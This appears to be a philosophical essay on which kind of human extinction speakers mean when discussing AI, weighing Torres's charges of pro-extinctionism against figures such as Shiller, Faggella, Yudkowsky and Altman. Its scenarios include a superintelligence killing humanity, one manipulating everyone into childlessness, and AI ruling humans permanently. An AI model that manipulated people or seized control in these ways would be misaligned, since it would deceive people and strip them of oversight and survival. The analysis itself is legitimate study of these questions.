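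These attachments matter even on Shiller's terms, because replacement must require little sacrifice from us, and losing something we care about is a sacrifice. AI heirs would reduce that loss where they could continue our work, as in physics, but probably not where people want grandchildren. Free choice doesn't remove the problem either, because every couple might have good private reasons for staying childless even though nearly all of them would regret the end of the species.

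Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a more modest role for successors. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve humanity. If a disaster brought humanity close to extinction, they think it might be useful to consider a successor that could preserve that value and hand it down. One can think Bequest is better than Empty World without agreeing with Shiller that it is better than human survival.

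### Can Torres object to Bequest?

Torres is, "with some qualifications", an equivalence theorist. They aren't a pro-extinctionist but have some sympathy with the arguments for that view, partly because Torres thinks suffering counts for more than happiness. Torres also sympathizes with some further-loss views, including one they call "humanism". They readily condemn Paperclips and Conquest, and think the suffering and death in such a catastrophe would be too great for anyone to imagine.

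Bequest is much harder for Torres to condemn, because nobody dies early in it and Torres sees nothing obviously bad in people freely choosing not to have children, even if everyone makes that choice. On a pure equivalence view, Bequest and Empty World are equally unobjectionable, and successors make no difference. Yet Torres calls the wish to replace humanity with posthumans a "particularly insidious form" of pro-extinctionism.

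Torres can consistently object that no real replacement would be like Bequest. In one of their scenarios, a superintelligence with a "superpower" of social manipulation persuades everyone to stop having children. Torres excuses this only if the superintelligence's arguments are good and nobody is coerced, and either condition would be hard to verify when the persuader is much cleverer than its audience. Even a nonviolent replacement could be miserable. Torres argues that people who know they are the last may feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause, and Benatar would even allow some extra births to ease the final generation's suffering. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company, which might comfort some of them.

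All these objections concern Going Extinct. If the choice really were free and the last generation content, Torres would have to claim, to still object to replacement, that *Homo sapiens* has some value that would disappear with it and that no AI could replace. Their sympathy for "humanism" may be compatible with that claim. But the same loss would occur in Empty World, so Torres would also have to regret voluntary extinction, which an equivalence theorist has no reason to do.

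## Working out which extinction a speaker means

People who warn about human extinction rarely mention futures like Bequest, in which the last humans peacefully leave the world to conscious AIs. Torres thinks this omission matters, and charges that many people in AI who talk of avoiding extinction would be appalled if humanity left behind nothing, or only machines that feel nothing, but would accept, and in some cases welcome, the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors took over. In the typology's terms, these speakers oppose final and normative extinction but not terminal extinction.

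### Two ambiguous words

In Tech Policy Press, Torres blames the confusion on two "linguistic tricks". One concerns the word "human". If humanity includes our posthuman descendants, *Homo sapiens* could die out next year without human extinction occurring. The other concerns "extinction". A speaker may use "human" to mean only *Homo sapiens*, but use "extinction" to mean only dying out without successors. Torres writes as though people use both tricks together, but either is enough to cause the confusion. If "humanity" already includes our successors, it can't disappear unless they do too, so the second trick adds nothing.

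"Trick" also implies an intention to mislead, but Greaves and MacAskill print their broad definition where any reader can check it. Someone who hears the term on a podcast can't check the definition, and Torres is probably right that such a listener will think of the species and agree.

In Truthdig, Torres gives the short form of the charge, claiming that these people mean final extinction when they talk about human extinction. This doesn't fit the most familiar fear, and the main one for many of them, which is that a superintelligence will kill everyone and outlast us. As in Paperclips, that extinction wouldn't be final, so anyone who cared only about final extinction would have no reason to fear it. Their fear makes sense if they also care what the successor is like, or about the people it would kill.

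### Two kinds of pro-extinctionism

Torres applies the word "pro-extinctionism" to two groups that would detest each other's ideal future. The first wants final extinction. It includes the efilists (from "life" spelled backwards), who want to end all life to end suffering. Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred of them. It also includes the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere. The second group wants posthumans to replace us and would regard final extinction as a tragedy. According to Torres, neither group sees a place for *Homo sapiens* in the future it prefers.

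The label fits Shiller, who explicitly recommends that we engineer our own extinction, but it fits less well when a speaker hopes people will change into something else.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, makes this distinction within the second group. AI successionists want autonomous AIs, built from scratch, to inherit the world. Others want the posthumans to be transformed versions of people, and many of them strongly object to AI successionism. Torres worries that journalists who have just discovered the successionists will overlook the others. So a speaker who attacks the idea of AI replacing us may still want us to become something that is no longer *Homo sapiens*.

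Sam Altman is Torres's main example. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) quotes a 1 May tweet in which Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". But in 2017 he had argued that our best chance of surviving superintelligence was to merge with it, and a year earlier he had told *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded. These remarks are consistent if Altman thinks the upload would still be him, though Torres thinks it would be a new species.

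Torres then overreaches, concluding that by Altman's account most of us will be enslaved and eliminated, and that this is Altman's best case. Altman described the alternative to merging as a conflict that either side might win. Torres, not Altman, predicts that the rich will merge and shut everyone else out.

### What the people Torres names have said

A speaker may want replacement, accept it on some condition, or never mention it. Torres's best-known examples include all of these.

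Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closest to simply wanting human extinction. In June 2025 he hosted a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". He defines a worthy successor, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, as a posthuman mind of such ability and moral worth that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government" and decide the future of life. He considers building one the great moral aim of AGI. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands Faggella to mean that we have a duty to create a superior species "and then step aside".

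Even Faggella's definition is less explicit than it sounds, because it concerns who governs, and a species can stop governing without dying out. It also requires the successor to be worthy, so he would presumably count replacement by an unworthy machine as a disaster.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is harder to assess because the evidence is second-hand. Torres often quotes the view, attributed to Page, that digital life is a "desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" as long as nobody tries to restrain digital minds. Torres writes in Truthdig that Page is "declaring" this, but in the article on merging that he has "reportedly argued" it. The second description is more careful, since the wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* summarises Page's side of an argument. Torres also reports that Page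 imagines humans merging with AI and many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best winning. If both reports are accurate, Page welcomes digital successors and seems relaxed about the possibility that unmodified humans will lose, though neither report indicates that he hopes they will.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, would accept humanity's replacement under certain conditions. Torres reports him saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity to get superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun, if this were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get them. He therefore ranks a universe with such beings and no humans above one with humans and no such beings. But he doesn't think the conditions hold. According to Asterisk, he believes that nobody knows how to build an artificial general intelligence that won't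 wipe us out, and he wants to pause AI research indefinitely.

In the Asterisk article, Ozy Brennan complains that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Moral philosophers often defend repugnant conclusions without acting on them, and Brennan thinks Torres has found little evidence that effective altruists, rationalists or longtermists act on theirs. This is a good reply to anyone who cites the trade-off as evidence of what Yudkowsky is trying to bring about. It is less helpful for deciding what he would count as a catastrophe, because a thought experiment is a good way to find out how someone ranks two outcomes.

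Torres also quotes him as suggesting that posthumans might "clear all the humans off the earth" and keep it as a park. In the future he describes, people have become digital beings, so he may mean that everyone will already have left. In 2025 Torres listed him among those who would replace us with separate AIs, but by October 2026 Torres was citing him as an example of a pro-extinctionist who isn't an AI successionist.

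Much of the evidence about the technology investor Peter Thiel's view is his hesitation over one question. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said that the question had many others implicit in it, and answered "Yes" when Douthat repeated it. Torres reports the whole exchange, including the answer. But Torres has also written that opposing human extinction is meaningless unless one explains the term, and by that standard Thiel was right to hesitate.

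Thiel's next remarks are better evidence. He wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, though he would rather keep a body than become a computer program that simulates him. If everyone did this, the result might be phyletic extinction. Torres adds that transhumanists like Thiel apparently want the new species "to take over and rule the world", but nothing in the exchange goes that far, and Thiel didn't discuss what should happen to people who decline.

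Toby Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres acknowledges that Ord never adds that our species should then die out. His sentence allows for a future in which some people change and others don't, and a reader can't tell from it whether Ord would regret the loss of those who don't.

A newer case is Elon Musk's October 2026 post, in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) reports that many people, including the AI critic Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI, took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. The metaphor suggests that our job will be over, but it doesn't settle whether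 we will still exist.

Nobody knows how common such views are. Torres calls pro-extinctionism "closer to the mainstream" in Silicon Valley, and cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI researchers who think it would be good to wipe out people. Faggella reported that researchers from all the top Western labs came to his symposium, but people attend talks they disagree with. Shapiro, who used to hold the successionist view, describes its supporters as a small but growing group. These accounts are anecdotal, and a survey that asked AI researchers separately about terminal and final extinction would provide better evidence.

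### Does indifference lead to extinction?

Torres calls the position of people like Ord "extinction neutralism", which is indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. In Truthdig, they argue that nearly everyone in the movements they call TESCREAL falls somewhere between neutralism and pro-extinctionism, and that the two are "essentially indistinguishable" in practice.

Silence isn't indifference, so Ord's sentence doesn't establish that he is even a neutralist. But suppose that he is. Torres's argument that it makes no difference goes like this:

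1. Posthumans would run the world, and humans would become useless to its economy, science and politics.
2. Humans would still use land, energy and other finite resources.
3. Posthumans could put those resources to what they consider better use.
4. They would therefore have good reason to get rid of us, and almost certainly would.
5. So anyone who promotes a posthuman future is promoting our extinction, whether or not they want it.

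By October 2026, Torres had applied the same reasoning to people who do want humans to survive. Torres uses the term "coexistence view" for the position that posthumans should exist but not replace us, and "replacement view" for the position that they should exist and replace us. Torres finds coexistence "totally implausible", and asks why posthumans would keep us around if we were useless and in the way.

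One answer is that people keep many things they have no use for. Torres compares our future position to that of the white rhino, whose survival is irrelevant to our economic and political systems. People pay guards to protect white rhinos, largely because they would be sorry to lose them, but people also killed so many that the northern subspecies is almost extinct. The comparison is therefore a better reason to worry about human extinction than to think it nearly certain.

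The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) offers a more general answer in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of transhumanism. One of the books, by the critic Adam Kirsch, likens transhumanists to environmental thinkers who would be glad to see humanity gone, and Torres draws much the same parallel. Ćirković replies that new forms of life needn't extinguish old ones. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the arrival of those that use it, simple cells found new niches after complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. He adds that most transhumanists don't regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, though he cites no survey either.

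Ćirković's examples refute the claim that successors must drive their predecessors extinct. But they do little to show that *Homo sapiens* would be safe, because they concern enormous groups and we are one species. Birds as a whole did well in the age of mammals even though a great many bird species did not. And microbes' survival never depended on another group choosing to leave them room. Ćirković also makes a concession that Torres could use. He writes that even if transhumanism eventually led to a world without us "in strict morphological sense", it needn't be a world without our values. That seems to treat normative extinction as the loss that matters most, which is roughly what Torres accuses transhumanists of doing.

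The outcome depends mostly on what the posthumans value. Torres's prediction is plausible for posthumans who want to get as much as possible out of every resource. It is much less plausible for posthumans who care about others, which is the kind many advocates insist on. If kind posthumans proved impossible, these advocates would have reason to reconsider building any. But an advocate who wants to maximise value might see nothing unkind in phasing humans out, and for that person Torres's move from neutralism to replacement needs little further argument.

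Even if Torres is right about what would happen, the fifth step confuses wanting an outcome with causing it. Someone deciding whether to support a posthuman project needs to know the likely result, but working out what a speaker means requires telling a wish from a mistaken forecast. One practical way to do this is to ask what the speaker would want if posthumans could leave Earth to ordinary humans indefinitely while giving up almost nothing themselves. Somebody who holds the coexistence view would insist on this arrangement, and a neutralist would not care either way. A convinced advocate of replacement would still want posthumans to take over the planet.

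### How people who work on AI risk use the word

Torres sometimes makes the charge against a whole field. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) argues that the traditional aims of AI safety are "broadly pro-extinctionist". In Torres's reading, an existential catastrophe is any event that prevents a utopia of digital posthumans, and an aligned superintelligence is one that causes no such catastrophe and therefore delivers the utopia. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) adds that our species would then almost certainly die out, so success at alignment would be as deadly as failure.

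The argument depends on the first definition. Bostrom does hope for posthumans, but the usual definition refers only to humanity's potential. Someone who thinks the best use of that potential is for healthy humans to keep living on Earth can use the term without changing its definition.

There is also direct evidence that people who study these risks use "extinction" in the narrow sense. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry defines human extinction in terms of the species and lists a post on what non-human descendants imply for existential risk. Researchers who estimate such risks often simply ask what could kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term for a state with no living members of *Homo sapiens*, which is Torres's demographic extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) even lists the wish for AI to replace humans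 and make a "fresh start" among the motives somebody might have for destroying humanity.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, openly acknowledges the ambiguity. It asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of humans kept running. It leaves the question open and suggests that people might at least agree to avoid every scenario that could count as human extinction.

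These texts are a good answer to the accusation of trickery but a weaker one to the accusation about values, since a person can define extinction as the end of our species and still not mind it much.

Brennan's other objection in Asterisk is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. Democrats and Republicans both assume that voters should choose their leaders, but agree on little else. Likewise, an effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who disagree about almost everything else in AI, both assume that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. This shared assumption gives a listener some reason to ask a speaker about successors, but not to presume the answer.

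Torres has since defined a "TESCREALIST" as someone who accepts the dominant Silicon Valley worldview. This makes it nearly true by definition that such people want posthumans, but it doesn't show how many people qualify. For example, an employee of an AI company who worries about extinction might not qualify.

### Three public statements

Four questions help when a speaker hasn't explained the word:

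- Who counts as human?
- Would a successor make up for the loss, and what would it have to be like?
- Does the speaker want replacement, accept it on some condition, or not mention it?
- Is the subject survival or control?

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of 2023 doesn't contain the word "human", but its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which would cause extinction by killing people, makes it clear enough that the signatories are concerned about AI killing everyone. The statement takes no position on a peaceful handover to AIs or on people gradually turning into something else. Someone who wants to upload their mind and someone who finds the idea horrifying could both sign it in good faith. That is probably an advantage in a statement meant to attract many signatures, but it also means the statement isn't evidence that the signatories want *Homo sapiens* to last.

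*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of American respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most of them were presumably thinking of people like themselves and their children. But people who worry that AI could kill us can hold almost any opinion about successors. Yudkowsky, with his trade-off, could have given the same answer as someone who wants humans to stay exactly as they are.

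The poll therefore can't support Torres's claim that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Torres may well be right about the large majority. To find out, a pollster would have to describe a voluntary replacement and ask whether it would be bad, and the experiments on Parfit's question suggest that the answers would depend heavily on the description.

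The third statement concerns control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This goes further than a promise of survival, because humans can survive without being in charge. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule us permanently. He told Teslo that this isn't his preferred outcome, but he thinks it much better than everyone dying. He accepts the loss of control and fears extinction, so his view is quite different from the one in OpenAI's statement, even though he, Altman and Brockman would all say they want humanity to survive.

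Taken literally, human control requires humans, so as long as it lasts it rules out Conquest, Bequest and every other future in which AIs exist without humans. But the statement leaves open who would count as human. If Altman merged with an AI or became an upload, as he has said he would love to, he might regard his own control as human control, while Torres would say that a posthuman was now in charge. The statement also leaves open how many people must share the control, and whether they must include people who stay biological. A journalist who wanted to know which extinction Altman opposes could start by asking him whether biological humans must share control.
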